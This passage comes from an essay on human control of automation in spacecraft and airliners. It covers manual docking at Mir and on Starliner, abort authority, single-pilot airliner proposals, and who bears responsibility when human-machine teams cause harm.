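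Engineers have never fully accepted the requirement for manual control. A NASA history of the rules lists it among the few that always cause the most trouble. Some engineers would rather set a reliability target and let designers decide how to meet it, which might mean leaving out manual controls. NASA has kept some fixed requirements because it cannot validate the reliability estimates. That is a sound reason when a new capsule may fly only a few times before carrying people.

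Because manual controls alone do not keep a crew informed, NASA's human-rating items also include a display of the automation's status, a way to shut it down, and a notice of what a decision aid cannot do.

### Mir: manual control without the measurements

On 25 June 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev, the commander of Russia's Mir station, was steering an uncrewed Progress cargo ship towards the station by remote control. Progress ships normally docked automatically using Kurs, a radar system made in Ukraine, and Russia wanted to know whether manual docking could save it the cost of Kurs. A test in March had failed when the picture from the Progress camera broke up, and the ship narrowly missed the station.

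Ground controllers suspected that the Kurs radar had interfered with the picture, so they had it turned off for the June test, which also removed the readings of distance and closing speed. Tsibliyev had to judge both from the size of Mir on a screen, where the station was hard to make out against the clouds below. His two crewmates searched for the ship through the windows with a handheld rangefinder and saw it too late. It came in too fast, hit a solar panel and punctured a module called Spektr. The crew cut the cables that ran through the hatch and sealed the module off. This saved the station, but the station lost about half its power.

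Russian officials at first blamed Tsibliyev. He had misjudged the approach, and his last ground training for it was more than four months earlier, long enough for unpractised skills to fade. But the planners had taken away measurements he needed and chosen an inhabited station as the target, exposing three people in orbit to the risk of a test meant to save money.

Early in Artemis II, NASA's 2026 flight around the Moon, the crew flew their Orion capsule by hand near the spent upper stage of their rocket, in a test planned to last about 70 minutes. Later crews will have to dock with a lunar lander, and it is much safer for pilots to learn how Orion handles near a spent stage that they do not have to touch.

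### Starliner: hand controls without thrusters

On 6 June 2024, Starliner approached the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024) describes about an hour of manual control that day. The thrusters began to shut down while the commander, Butch Wilmore, was flying the approach.

After two of Starliner's thrusters failed, Wilmore would no longer have had full control of the spacecraft if one more had failed. The flight rules would normally have required the crew to break off the docking, but NASA waived them, according to Jalopnik's *Astronauts Lost Control Of Boeing Starliner While Docking With International Space Station*, which draws on an interview Wilmore gave to Ars Technica. Two more thrusters then failed, and Starliner could no longer move forwards.

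Central Florida Public Media's *Starliner's remarkable journey and the human factors of NASA missions* (2025) reports that controllers asked Wilmore to give up control so that they could reset the thrusters from the ground. Once two were working again, he resumed flying, but another thruster soon failed. Controllers eventually recovered four of the five that had shut down, and Starliner docked automatically.

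SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) reports NASA's finding that fault-detection software had turned off Starliner's thrusters. The most probable causes were propellant that partly vaporised before it reached the engine, a Teflon part that swelled out of place and restricted the flow, and the number of firings the guidance system commanded. The investigators found that manual flying had not contributed to the shutdowns.

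Wilmore still thought highly of the controls. He told Boeing he had been tempted to give the craft a one, the best possible handling rating, and Barber (2025) quotes him praising a backup mode that connects the hand controllers directly to the thrusters. His praise is compatible with how much danger he was in, because a spacecraft can respond precisely to its pilot and still be one failure away from not responding at all. Starliner gave its crew the manual control that NASA's rules require, but that control depended on the same thrusters as the autopilot.

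The investigators approved of the decision to dock. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), they reasoned that backing away for another attempt or heading straight home could have made the thruster problems worse and put the crew in greater danger. Human judgment proved better than following the written rule in this case, but nobody could be sure of that when NASA waived the rule, and an uncontrolled capsule would also have threatened the seven people already on the station.

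Although the crew docked unhurt, NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because of the loss of manoeuvrability and the cost. Starliner returned empty that September. During the descent, a thruster on the crew capsule failed, and if its one remaining backup had also failed, anyone on board would have died. In *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, Emily B (2026) gives January 2027 as the date for the next flight, which will carry only cargo. Astronauts must wait until 2028 because of further safety redesigns, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

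### Cygnus XL: a safeguard that stopped a healthy engine

In September 2025, software also shut down a working engine on Cygnus XL, an uncrewed cargo ship built by Northrop Grumman. The ship's main engine stopped early during two burns meant to raise its orbit towards the station. NASA later explained that the engine had worked as intended, and that an early-warning system had stopped it because of a conservative safeguard in the software's settings. Controllers drew up a new plan, and the station's robotic arm caught the ship on 18 September, a day late.

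Protection against an engine fire justifies an unnecessary shutdown that causes a one-day delay. But stopping is safe only when the spacecraft can wait. A ship arriving at Mars has to brake at the right moment or it will fly past, so the same cautious setting could kill the crew. Japan's Akatsuki probe missed Venus in 2010 after a real fault stopped its engine early, and it took five years to get another chance. Designers therefore need different shutdown thresholds for different phases of a flight, and the crew needs to know which one is active.

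### A leak twenty minutes from Earth

Controllers could reset Starliner's thrusters and reschedule Cygnus because they were in almost instant contact with both. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars.

*Extreme Problem Solving*, by McTigue, Parisi and colleagues, describes how much ground support a Mars crew would lose. When something goes wrong on the space station, more than 80 specialists on the ground are ready to respond, with over 600 years of combined console experience. A Mars crew would have about four people. Between 2002 and 2019, the station had 18 vehicle faults that needed urgent diagnosis, about one a year. At that rate, a three-year round trip to Mars would have three, though a Mars ship would differ from the station in size, age and design.

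Space station crews are poorly prepared to work without help from the ground. McTigue and colleagues found that ground staff often use data the crew cannot see, and that astronauts learn to follow instructions from the ground exactly.

A hypothetical leak shows how the work would have to change. A ship is 360 million kilometres from Earth, where a signal takes 20 minutes each way. It has three equal-sized modules connected by open hatches, and the air pressure is 100 kilopascals (kPa), about the same as at sea level. A tiny meteoroid punctures the storage module, and pressure throughout the ship begins to fall by 1 kPa a minute. The crew have 30 minutes to get behind a closed hatch or into spacesuits before the pressure reaches 70 kPa. A real leak would slow as the pressure fell, but this example assumes a constant rate for simplicity.

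| Minutes after the hole | Pressure | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 kPa everywhere | Two independent sensors agree; the alarm sounds, and data starts on its way to Earth | Software |
| 6 | 94 kPa everywhere | All four astronauts are in the living quarters, and they close the hatches | Crew |
| 8 | 88 kPa in storage, 94 kPa elsewhere | The readings show which module is leaking | Software reports, crew confirms |
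| 8 to 14 | Storage falls to 70 kPa | Somebody could go in to look for the hole | Crew |
| 21 | Living quarters steady | Earth receives the first data | Nobody on Earth can affect the first half-hour |
| 41 or later | Living quarters steady | The first possible reply arrives | Earth advises on repairs and the rest of the mission |

After the hatches close, the storage module loses pressure three times as fast because the same amount of air is escaping from a third of the volume. The faster drop makes the leak easy to find, but it would leave anyone still inside with only eight minutes. Software should not close the hatch by itself in this case, because it may not detect that someone is asleep or injured inside, and the crew has time to account for everyone first.

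A hole ten times larger would bring the whole ship to 70 kPa in three minutes. The software might then have to close the hatches without the crew's approval, even with a person on the leaking side. The crew should agree before launch on when the software may do that, since they would have no time to discuss it during the leak.

At minute 8, the commander must decide whether anyone should spend the remaining six minutes looking for the hole. The software can show how much time is left and which food and spare parts are in the module. The crew should judge how much risk those supplies are worth, because they would take the risk and might need the supplies.

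Automation could hide a cabin leak. Many pressure systems release stored gas to replace what the cabin loses, so the pressure might stay at 100 kPa while the tanks emptied, much as the China Airlines autopilot masked a failing engine. The display therefore has to show how much gas the system is adding as well as the cabin pressure.

Specialists on Earth could still spend hours working out how to patch the hole, whether to refill the module, and how to ration what is left. But their advice would be based on data at least 20 minutes old and take another 20 minutes to arrive, and the crew might have changed something by then. Each message should therefore state the conditions under which the advice holds, such as a minimum pressure in the storage module.

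McTigue and colleagues think software could help a crew monitor data, spot patterns and find the right documents, but could not replace mission control's experience. They wrote before today's large language models existed, so they may have underestimated what software can do. A crew relying on a model's diagnosis would still need a way to check it, because mission control would take at least 40 minutes to answer.

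### Rover teams as a model

People already work with machines on Mars across this delay. Scientists and engineers on Earth choose what to investigate and send a plan, and the rover finds its own way around rocks. Janet Vertesi, a Princeton sociologist who has studied and advised NASA's spacecraft teams, thinks other workplaces should copy them. In *NASA's Mars rovers could inspire a more ethical future for AI*, Vertesi (2023) argues that the rovers extend what people can do instead of replacing them. For example, a rover's camera can record infrared light that human eyes cannot see, but its software cannot turn the pictures into scientific findings, which requires experts to discuss them.

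For a Mars crew, this would favour software that searches thousands of readings for an odd trend and shows it to the astronauts, rather than software that gives a diagnosis. The astronauts would also keep practising their own judgement.

Vertesi goes too far in claiming that many of the ethical problems with AI disappear when organisations build teams like those that run rovers. Rover teams avoid several of the hardest problems because nobody is on board. A rover that meets something unexpected can usually stop and wait while people think, but a crew losing air cannot. Her model therefore suits the hours after a leak better than the first few minutes.

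She also reports that engineers wept when dust storms threatened the rovers Spirit and Opportunity. She distinguishes this care from mistaking a machine for a person. It probably makes people look after their equipment well, but on a crewed ship it could be a drawback if astronauts who had kept a system running for two years were slow to abandon it.

### What astronauts can consent to

Astronauts volunteer for dangerous work, but their agreement does not settle how much danger is acceptable. In 2014, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, advised NASA on the health risks of long missions. Its ethics chapter, *Recommendations for Ethics Principles*, sets out six principles: avoid harm, provide benefit, keep a favourable balance of risk and benefit, respect autonomy, be fair, and show fidelity. Fidelity means that when a society asks people to take risks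 on its behalf, it owes them something in return, including care after they come home.

The committee applied these principles to three decisions. NASA must first decide whether missions that exceed its normal health limits can be acceptable at all, then whether a particular mission is, and only then who should go. An astronaut's consent is considered at the last stage, so it cannot justify a mission that NASA should have rejected at the first or second.

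The committee was concerned mainly with hazards such as radiation, but its reasoning also applies to automation. It compares astronauts with volunteers in medical research, who accept partly unknown risks for benefits that go mostly to other people. It also points out that a patient who freely agrees to an operation still leaves the choice of technique to the surgeon. Similarly, an astronaut agrees to fly in a capsule without approving each line of its software, and the engineers remain responsible for choosing that software well.

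Unlike a research volunteer, who can normally leave a study at any time, an astronaut halfway to Mars cannot withdraw, so consent before the flight has to cover more than it would in a clinic. That consent may also be less free than it looks. NASA chose eight astronauts from more than 6,000 applicants in one recent selection, and somebody who has waited years for a flight has strong reasons not to question the spacecraft.

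Astronauts need an accurate account of a risk to consent to it. Both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights had thruster failures, and tests before the first one had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their approved limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem, and the investigators said it had mischaracterised how serious the risk was. Wilmore and his crewmate Suni Williams, both experienced test pilots, knew that a first crewed flight was dangerous, but they could not properly weigh the thruster risk if NASA itself had misjudged it.

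After the docking, while managers argued about whether the crew should return on Starliner, engineers with unwelcome views also felt dismissed. Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026) quotes one who told the investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed." A crew's consent depends on such people because they are often the first to know what is wrong.

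Like pilots, astronauts need to know what triggers the automation and what it will do. Before a flight, they should also learn which of its actions they cannot reverse and which commands ground controllers can send. They should hear about every unexplained fault on earlier flights, including faults that managers consider minor. If any part of the software is a learned controller, they need to know which conditions were missing from its training.

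US law requires much less for commercial flights. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's *14 CFR Part 460*, an operator must tell its crew in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. This notice does not explain how the spacecraft will behave.

Some risks will remain unknown to everyone. The committee's approach is to start cautiously and raise the risk only as experience accumulates, just as drug developers give a new medicine to one patient before giving it to many. The Orion piloting test and the cargo-only Starliner flight follow this approach. Mir's planners did the opposite when, after a near miss, they removed a source of information and tried again.

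### Who may order an abort

In September 1983, a fire broke out beneath a Soyuz rocket shortly before launch. The two cosmonauts inside could not see the fire or start the escape system themselves. The fire had burned through the control cables, so two people on the ground had to send the escape command by radio. The escape rocket pulled the capsule clear seconds before the launcher exploded.

In December 1965, Gemini 6's engines ignited and then shut down, but a clock in the cockpit started as if the rocket had lifted off. If it had lifted off, it would have fallen back and exploded, so the rules called for the crew to eject. Wally Schirra did not pull the ejection handle because he had felt no movement. The rocket had not left the pad, and the same spacecraft reached orbit three days later.

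Both ground controllers and the crew should be able to start an abort during launch, because ground controllers had the better evidence in 1983 and the crew had it in 1965. Software should be able to start one too, because a failing rocket can explode faster than anyone can react. NASA's override rule lets the crew cancel a mistaken automatic abort if there is time. This arrangement will produce some unnecessary aborts, which are dangerous, but missing a necessary one would usually be worse.

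An abort in orbit is less clearly the cautious choice, as Starliner's approach showed. There is often time to talk, so it matters more that everyone knows who decides. Investigators found that authority was unclear in the weeks after Starliner docked because NASA's commercial crew programme, its station programme and Boeing had overlapping roles. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety panel, thought that promptly declaring a mishap would have greatly clarified who was to decide on the crew's return. The two astronauts could wait on the station and argue for more tests, and they eventually came home on a Crew Dragon after 286 days in space.

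Before launch, NASA should name one person to make such a decision. The crew should also be able to refuse a ride home they consider unsafe, at least while they have somewhere safe to wait, because they know the risk and will bear all of it.

On the way to Mars, neither the crew nor the ground could order an abort in NASA's usual sense of an early return to Earth. The ship would be moving too fast to turn round with the fuel it carries, and the quickest way home may lead past Mars and take many months. The commander would need full authority over any decision that cannot wait for a reply from Earth, including the power to reject an instruction that no longer fits the situation on board.

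## Flying airliners with fewer pilots

An airline pilot can turn to a colleague in the next seat for help, but manufacturers have proposed flying large airliners with only one pilot in the cockpit for part or all of the flight.

The more modest proposal, extended minimum-crew operations, keeps two pilots on board. They would take off, climb, descend and land together, but in cruise one would leave to sleep while the other stayed at the controls with the autopilot on. Most countries require a third pilot on flights of more than eight hours and a fourth beyond twelve, according to *El empuje por automatizar los aviones para eliminar las posiciones de pilotos* (2026), a column in the Dominican newspaper Diario Libre. The proposal could make some of those extra pilots unnecessary. Single-pilot operations would go further, with only one pilot on board for the whole flight. Some of the missing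 pilot's work would be done by a virtual co-pilot, which EASA gives as an example of its AI level 2B.

Airlines have cut crews before. The De Havilland Comet of 1952 had two pilots, a flight engineer and a radio operator who also navigated, while the Airbus A350 of 2015 has only two pilots, according to ATI's *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), a British industry paper. Those cuts removed specialists but left two people who could fly the aircraft.

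### What the second pilot does

The second pilot checks the first one's work. If one pilot dials in the wrong altitude, the other has a chance to see it. A pilot flying alone can also check their own work, but whatever caused the mistake may also keep them from noticing it.

Two pilots also share the workload, which matters little in a quiet cruise and a great deal in an emergency.

When an aircraft has two pilots, one can land it if the other collapses. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident data from 1980 to 1989. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. On charter and similar flights, 32 cases led to 32 deaths, all on aircraft with a single pilot. An automatic landing system such as Garmin's might prevent some such deaths today.

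Pilots rarely collapse suddenly, but those surveyed for EASA reported noticing milder impairment, or "subtle incapacitation", in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot alone for two and a half hours would be impaired on about one occasion in 200 (0.002 × 2.5 = 0.005). This estimate is rough because the survey did not define subtle incapacitation, the answers probably included severe tiredness, and pilots who had seen a case may have been more willing to reply.

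A second pilot can also stop a colleague who intends to crash. The Germanwings co-pilot crashed the plane while he was alone in the cockpit, and single-pilot cruise would routinely leave one pilot alone there for hours.

### EASA's study of reduced crews

EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether flying with one pilot during cruise could be as safe as flying with two pilots throughout. They reviewed the scientific literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots, and ran experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Zon and Roelen (2025) then went through the events a crew might face, from a routine radio call to a fire, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep.

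| Hazard | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks the pilot's decisions | In a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the mistake stood until the resting pilot returned |
| The pilot falls ill or asleep | In one experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off; no single device detects every kind of incapacity |
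| The other pilot wakes up groggy | Earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes, but most pilots in one experiment found it hard to wait out a fixed recovery period |
| The cabin loses pressure | At 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask |
| The pilot needs the toilet | Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average, and the period under test lasted two and a half hours |

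Some results were more favorable to the proposal. Pilots flying alone in a normal cruise found the workload comfortable. Crews also handled an engine fire as well after cutting short a one-pilot period as they did when there had been no such period. However, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

Zon and Roelen concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety for a one-pilot cruise, which is a weaker finding than showing that it is dangerous. The researchers could not judge how well the manufacturers' planned systems would work because they had not been given the details. But since the manufacturers are asking for the rules to change, it is reasonable to expect them to supply the evidence.

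Supporters can also point out that one pilot already flies alone at times. European rules allow "controlled rest", in which a pilot naps for up to 45 minutes and then takes 20 minutes to recover. The proposal would extend this practice to more than three times the length, however, and the resting pilot might be outside the cockpit.

EASA has paused its work on single-pilot operations. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going ahead. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, the systems it expects to see first include ones for managing workload, monitoring the pilot's health and detecting security threats.

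Flying with one pilot throughout is harder still, because the pilot could collapse seconds after take-off. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck reason that the aircraft would have to detect this almost instantly and then fly and land by itself. The pilot would be left to watch the automation and make an occasional difficult decision, a combination Bainbridge thought people handle badly. A pilot on the ground could help, but having one for every aircraft would save nothing. One who covered several aircraft would have to take over suddenly in an emergency, over a radio link that an attacker might jam.

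### NASA's comparison of two pilots and one

*Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) summarises a study, published in 2017 by Randall Bailey and colleagues at NASA, that compared three kinds of crew: two pilots, two pilots with one resting until called back, and one pilot alone. Thirty-six airline pilots, in 18 crews, flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque. Besides normal flights, they faced six kinds of failure, including false airspeed readings, a fuel leak and a rudder trim that moved by itself.

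Two-pilot crews followed checklists more accurately and kept closer to the intended flight path. They could also draw on more experience, and some remembered a suitable airport that pilots rarely use. During failures, pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload, dropped tasks and skipped steps. They rated flying alone as unacceptably unsafe even on normal flights, but considered flying while a colleague rested acceptable until something failed.

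The details of one test make the NASA team's report that every pilot landed safely seem generous. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*, by Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, describes what happened when both electrical generators failed, leaving the pilots without an autopilot and with as little as 30 minutes of battery power. Six crews of each kind faced this failure. Crews with a resting pilot took almost four minutes longer, on average, than full crews to start the right checklist. One pilot flying alone never extended the flaps and landed at 200 knots instead of about 140. His aircraft ran off the side of the runway before he steered it back on, and so did one flown by a crew with a resting pilot.

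Full crews struggled too. No crew managed the cabin pressure properly, and the only one that avoided losing it was a pilot flying alone.

The experiment used a present-day cockpit without the new systems that manufacturers promise, so it shows what a second pilot adds now and may overstate the harm of removing one in the future. But a pilot woken from deep sleep would probably have done worse than the resting pilots in the experiment, who wore a device that blocked sight and sound and, in the generator test, returned to duty after two minutes.

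Some evidence comes from real flights, but it is hard to interpret. *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft* (Htin, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 the FAA ended exemptions that had let one pilot fly several older Cessna Citation jets certified for two. The agency had found that the exempted jets had about twice the accident rate of comparable Citations approved for one pilot, according to AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*. Both groups flew with one pilot, so the figures do not show how a second pilot would have affected safety. The FAA also counted accidents per aircraft, not per hour flown, which would skew the comparison if aircraft in one group flew more hours.

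### What companies are building

Merlin, a Boston company, is testing an AI pilot. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a flight in a Cessna Caravan on which the system listened to a mock controller and answered by radio in a computerised voice. It began a turn after the test pilot said "Authorize", so he was still in the loop for that decision.

Merlin's announcements go beyond what regulators have approved. In August 2026, Merlin (2026) said that it had reached a major milestone with New Zealand's aviation authority, which was working with the FAA. *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026) describes this milestone as a software-verification review of Merlin's flight-control and communication functions. Such a review checks that software meets its requirements, but does not approve flight without a pilot. Software can also meet its requirements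 and still be dangerous, as MCAS was. Merlin and the authority have also agreed on what evidence the AI that handles radio messages will need, but this agreement does not mean that Merlin has the evidence.

In May, Merlin (2026) announced a version of its system for large cargo aircraft that would work alongside pilots. In July, it signed a memorandum with the Israeli manufacturer IAI to explore the idea (Ryan, 2026, *Merlin, IAI Explore Autonomy for Cargo Aircraft*). It also plans a $500,000 demonstration of uncrewed medical evacuation in Morocco (Ryan, 2026, *Merlin To Test Autonomous Caravan for Military Casualty Evacuations*).

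Merlin says its system has logged hundreds of flights. Test flights can reveal faults, but a few hundred cannot show that a system is as safe as an airline crew. Even 500 flights without an accident would show only, at 95% confidence, that the accident rate is below about 3 in 500, and test pilots on board could have prevented accidents that the system would have caused.

Air taxis, small electric aircraft for short trips, are designed from the start for one pilot or none. Joby and Archer, two American companies, have designed theirs for one pilot and four passengers. Wisk, which Boeing owns, plans to carry four passengers with no pilot on board and a supervisor on the ground. In China, EHang's two-seat EH216-S has no pilot, and the country's regulator certified its design in 2023.

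Approval of a small air taxi would not show that a single pilot is safe enough for an airliner. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck note that regulators allow one pilot in small aircraft partly because fewer people would die in a crash. That reasoning makes sense for limiting the number of deaths in a crash, but it does not help the individual passenger, for whom dying is equally bad in either aircraft.

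### Who wants fewer pilots

Airliners that need fewer pilots would give airlines a new reason to buy from manufacturers. Harris (2023), in *Single-pilot airline operations*, reports that most major manufacturers and cockpit suppliers are working on single-pilot aircraft. Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* describes a project by Airbus and Cathay Pacific that aimed to have one pilot at the controls for most of a long flight by 2025.

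Airlines want lower costs and enough pilots to fly their schedules. Boeing estimates that the world's airlines will need more than 600,000 new pilots over two decades, though Boeing benefits if airlines believe they can keep expanding. Airlines disagree about reducing crews, and Forbes reports that Lufthansa ran trials but had no plans to adopt smaller crews.

The savings are uncertain. Diario Libre suggests that long-haul airlines could cut total operating costs by 2% to 3%, but gives no source. Zon and Roelen expected no such benefit unless regulators also changed the limits on pilots' working hours, and found that airlines would face new training costs. If they are right, the economic case depends on pilots working longer hours as well as flying alone.

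Regulators have reason to be cautious because they get much of the blame for a crash and little credit for cheaper tickets. They also face pressure from the industry, and EASA lists the industry's needs among its reasons for starting the research.

Pilot unions want to protect passengers as well as their members' jobs and pay. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told the UN aviation agency that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. EASA's researchers reached a weaker conclusion, that nobody can currently demonstrate equal safety. *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck*, from ALPA, the main North American union, quotes NASA's finding that flying alone in an emergency is unacceptable. That finding rests partly on ratings by pilots, who have a stake in the answer, but also on missed checklist steps and poor landings, which are not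 matters of opinion.

### Are most accidents really human error?

Merlin's chief executive, Matthew George, told CNN that human error still causes 80% of aviation accidents. Etherington and colleagues write that the flight crew contributed to more than 60% of fatal accidents involving large transport aircraft. They add that there is little or no data on how many accidents crews prevent.

Without that number, we can't tell from the percentage whether removing pilots would help. Suppose that crews must correct 10,000 problems in a million flights. They fail four times, and each failure causes a crash. A fifth aircraft crashes for a reason nobody on board could have affected, so human error causes 80% of the crashes. Now suppose that automation replaces the crews and handles 99.9% of the same problems. It fails ten times, so 11 aircraft crash instead of five, although pilot error causes none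 of the crashes.

Real crews catch many problems. Observers who ride in airline cockpits for safety audits record errors on most flights, nearly all of them harmless. A pilot who corrects a colleague's wrong altitude has little reason to report it. The wrong diversion airport in EASA's experiment would not have appeared in accident statistics, because the crew corrected it after the second pilot came back.

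"Human error" also covers very different accidents. At San Francisco, the Asiana crew let a working aircraft get too slow, and better automation might have prevented the crash. In the 737 MAX accidents, the pilots were struggling with a fault that automation had created. The statistic supports giving pilots better help, but it is a poor argument for removing one of them, because the remaining pilot can make the same mistakes with nobody there to notice.

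### Who gains and who takes the risk

Airlines would receive any savings first, though competition might force them to pass some on to passengers. Pilots might get more rest on long flights, but some would lose work. The added risk would fall on everyone on board and on people under the flight path.

Lower fares can sometimes justify a small added risk. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety rules. By that measure, cutting a $500 ticket by $13, or 2.6%, would compensate a passenger for an extra one-in-a-million risk of dying. Arnold Barnett, a researcher at MIT, put the worldwide risk between 2018 and 2022 at about one death per 13.7 million passenger boardings, so the extra risk would make flying about 15 times as dangerous. Few passengers would agree to that for $13, and the airline might keep the savings instead of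 lowering fares.

EASA and the FAA avoid this trade by asking for an equivalent level of safety. An airline that met that standard would not need each passenger's consent, just as it does not ask for consent to a new type of engine. Below that standard, consent would matter, but passengers could not meaningfully give it because they cannot assess a system for detecting a sleeping pilot, any more than they could assess MCAS. Telling them the crew size when they book would be honest, but an airline cannot tell them the size of the risk if nobody knows it. People on the ground would also face the risk and would have no choice about it.

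Carrying passengers without a pilot could be easier to justify when their alternative is worse. A wounded soldier whom no crewed aircraft can reach has far more to gain from an uncrewed flight than a holidaymaker has from a cheaper ticket.

Starting with cargo, as Merlin plans to do on large aircraft, would spare passengers the risk while airlines gather evidence. But the lone pilot and people on the ground would still face it. A manufacturer has suggested, among other safeguards, having cabin crew check on a lone pilot during cruise, but cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

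## Who is responsible when the human-machine team causes harm

US law makes one person answer for every flight, whether or not that pilot has colleagues to share the work. *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR, 2026) makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also makes an airline captain responsible for the safety of the passengers, crew, cargo and aircraft, and gives the captain authority "without limitation" over the other crew members. That airline rule dates from 1964, when captains delegated mostly to people, who could explain their actions afterwards and could lose their licences.

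Even under these rules, others besides the captain can be held responsible for an accident. The FAA can suspend or revoke a careless pilot's licence, but courts can still hold the airline or the manufacturer liable.

### What a pilot cannot delegate

Aerospace America (2026) reports on a talk by Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, about what section 91.3 means for automation. She said a pilot can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. The pilot therefore remains fully responsible for safety, however many tasks the automation performs.

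Pritchett considers this a bad arrangement because people monitor poorly and most automation cannot detect its own limits and signal that it needs help. She also said that a technical malfunction occurs on roughly 20% of normal airline flights and that the pilots usually deal with it quietly, so accident statistics leave out the trouble they prevent. In just over half of accidents, pilots face a technical failure they cannot fix.

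She is right about the law, but delegating to automation differs from delegating to a person. A captain can ask about a first officer's experience before letting them fly the approach, and can refuse. The captain did not choose the autopilot and cannot question it. The manufacturer designed it, the regulator approved it and the airline bought it.

Having a duty, deserving blame and having to pay are separate matters. Section 91.3 gives the duty to the captain. A captain who used the automation within its limits, monitored it as well as a trained person can and took over as soon as possible has fulfilled that duty and does not deserve blame if the aircraft still crashes. The airline or its insurer will usually pay whether or not the captain is to blame.

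### Three accounts of responsibility

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they know how it will behave and can control it. The manufacturer of a conventional machine is responsible for it, or the operator is if they ignore the manual. But if a machine changes its own behaviour as it learns, neither can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

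The argument is strongest for a machine that keeps learning in service. AFRL's docking controllers stopped learning before their final tests, so engineers could measure how often the controllers failed. Even if engineers cannot predict a particular failure, they may know roughly how many to expect, and they choose whether to release the system. The law can also make a manufacturer compensate victims without proof of fault, but this does not establish that anyone deserves blame.

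The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more worried about blame falling on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, protecting the reputation of the system and its makers. Her examples include the crash of Air France 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

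In another case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Hobbs and Li cite the investigators' finding that automation complacency was a major factor. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the woman in the driver's seat, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Police said she had been streaming a television programme, so she was probably partly at fault. Elish's idea is difficult to apply here because she warns that an operator may be taking too much of the blame, but does not provide a standard for judging how much the operator should take.

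Courts sometimes hold people other than the operator responsible. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic company involved in the Überlingen collision, three of them managers. The controller on duty that night had been killed in 2004 by a man whose wife and children died in the collision.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" over an automated system:

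- **Tracking:** the system responds to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. A ground-collision system that stays out of a deliberate low pass but saves an unconscious pilot does this well.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that they are answerable for its effects.

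On this account, a person can approve every action and still lack control, for example if they press "accept" without the information they need to judge the action. A system that runs without supervision might meet both conditions. Tracking is the weak point because a pilot, an airline and a passenger can have conflicting reasons, and the condition does not settle whose should prevail.

### One incident and three verdicts

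A hypothetical incident shows how the accounts differ. A captain is steering an airliner in to land while a machine-learning program manages its speed. The wind shifts from a headwind to a tailwind, which reduces the airspeed, but the program keeps the engines at idle to save fuel. The captain has eight seconds to add power. She spends the first six listening to air traffic control, then notices the low speed and pushes the thrust levers forward. The aircraft hits the runway hard, and three passengers are badly injured.

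In simulator tests, the manufacturer had found that the program let the speed fall too far in 3 of every 10,000 approaches with this kind of wind shift. Its engineers could not explain why, and assumed pilots would notice the drop in speed and correct it. The manual's only guidance on this is to monitor airspeed. The airline trained its pilots with a 40-minute online course.

| Account | The captain | The manufacturer and the airline |
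|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Could not predict the failure, so does not deserve blame for it | The engineers could not predict this particular failure either, so perhaps nobody does |
| Moral crumple zone | Will probably take more blame than her two seconds of real control justify | Will probably take too little |
| Meaningful human control | Accepted responsibility without knowing the flaw | Should not have put the system into service in this form |

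The responsibility gap is much smaller than it looks. Suppose the fleet makes 1,000 approaches a day and 1% of them meet such a wind shift. The expected number of failures a day is

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.0003 = 0.003,

or about one every 11 months. Nobody could have predicted that the program would fail on this flight, but the manufacturer could have predicted that it would fail on some flight within a year or so. It also chose to rely on pilots to prevent the harm without telling them what to look for.

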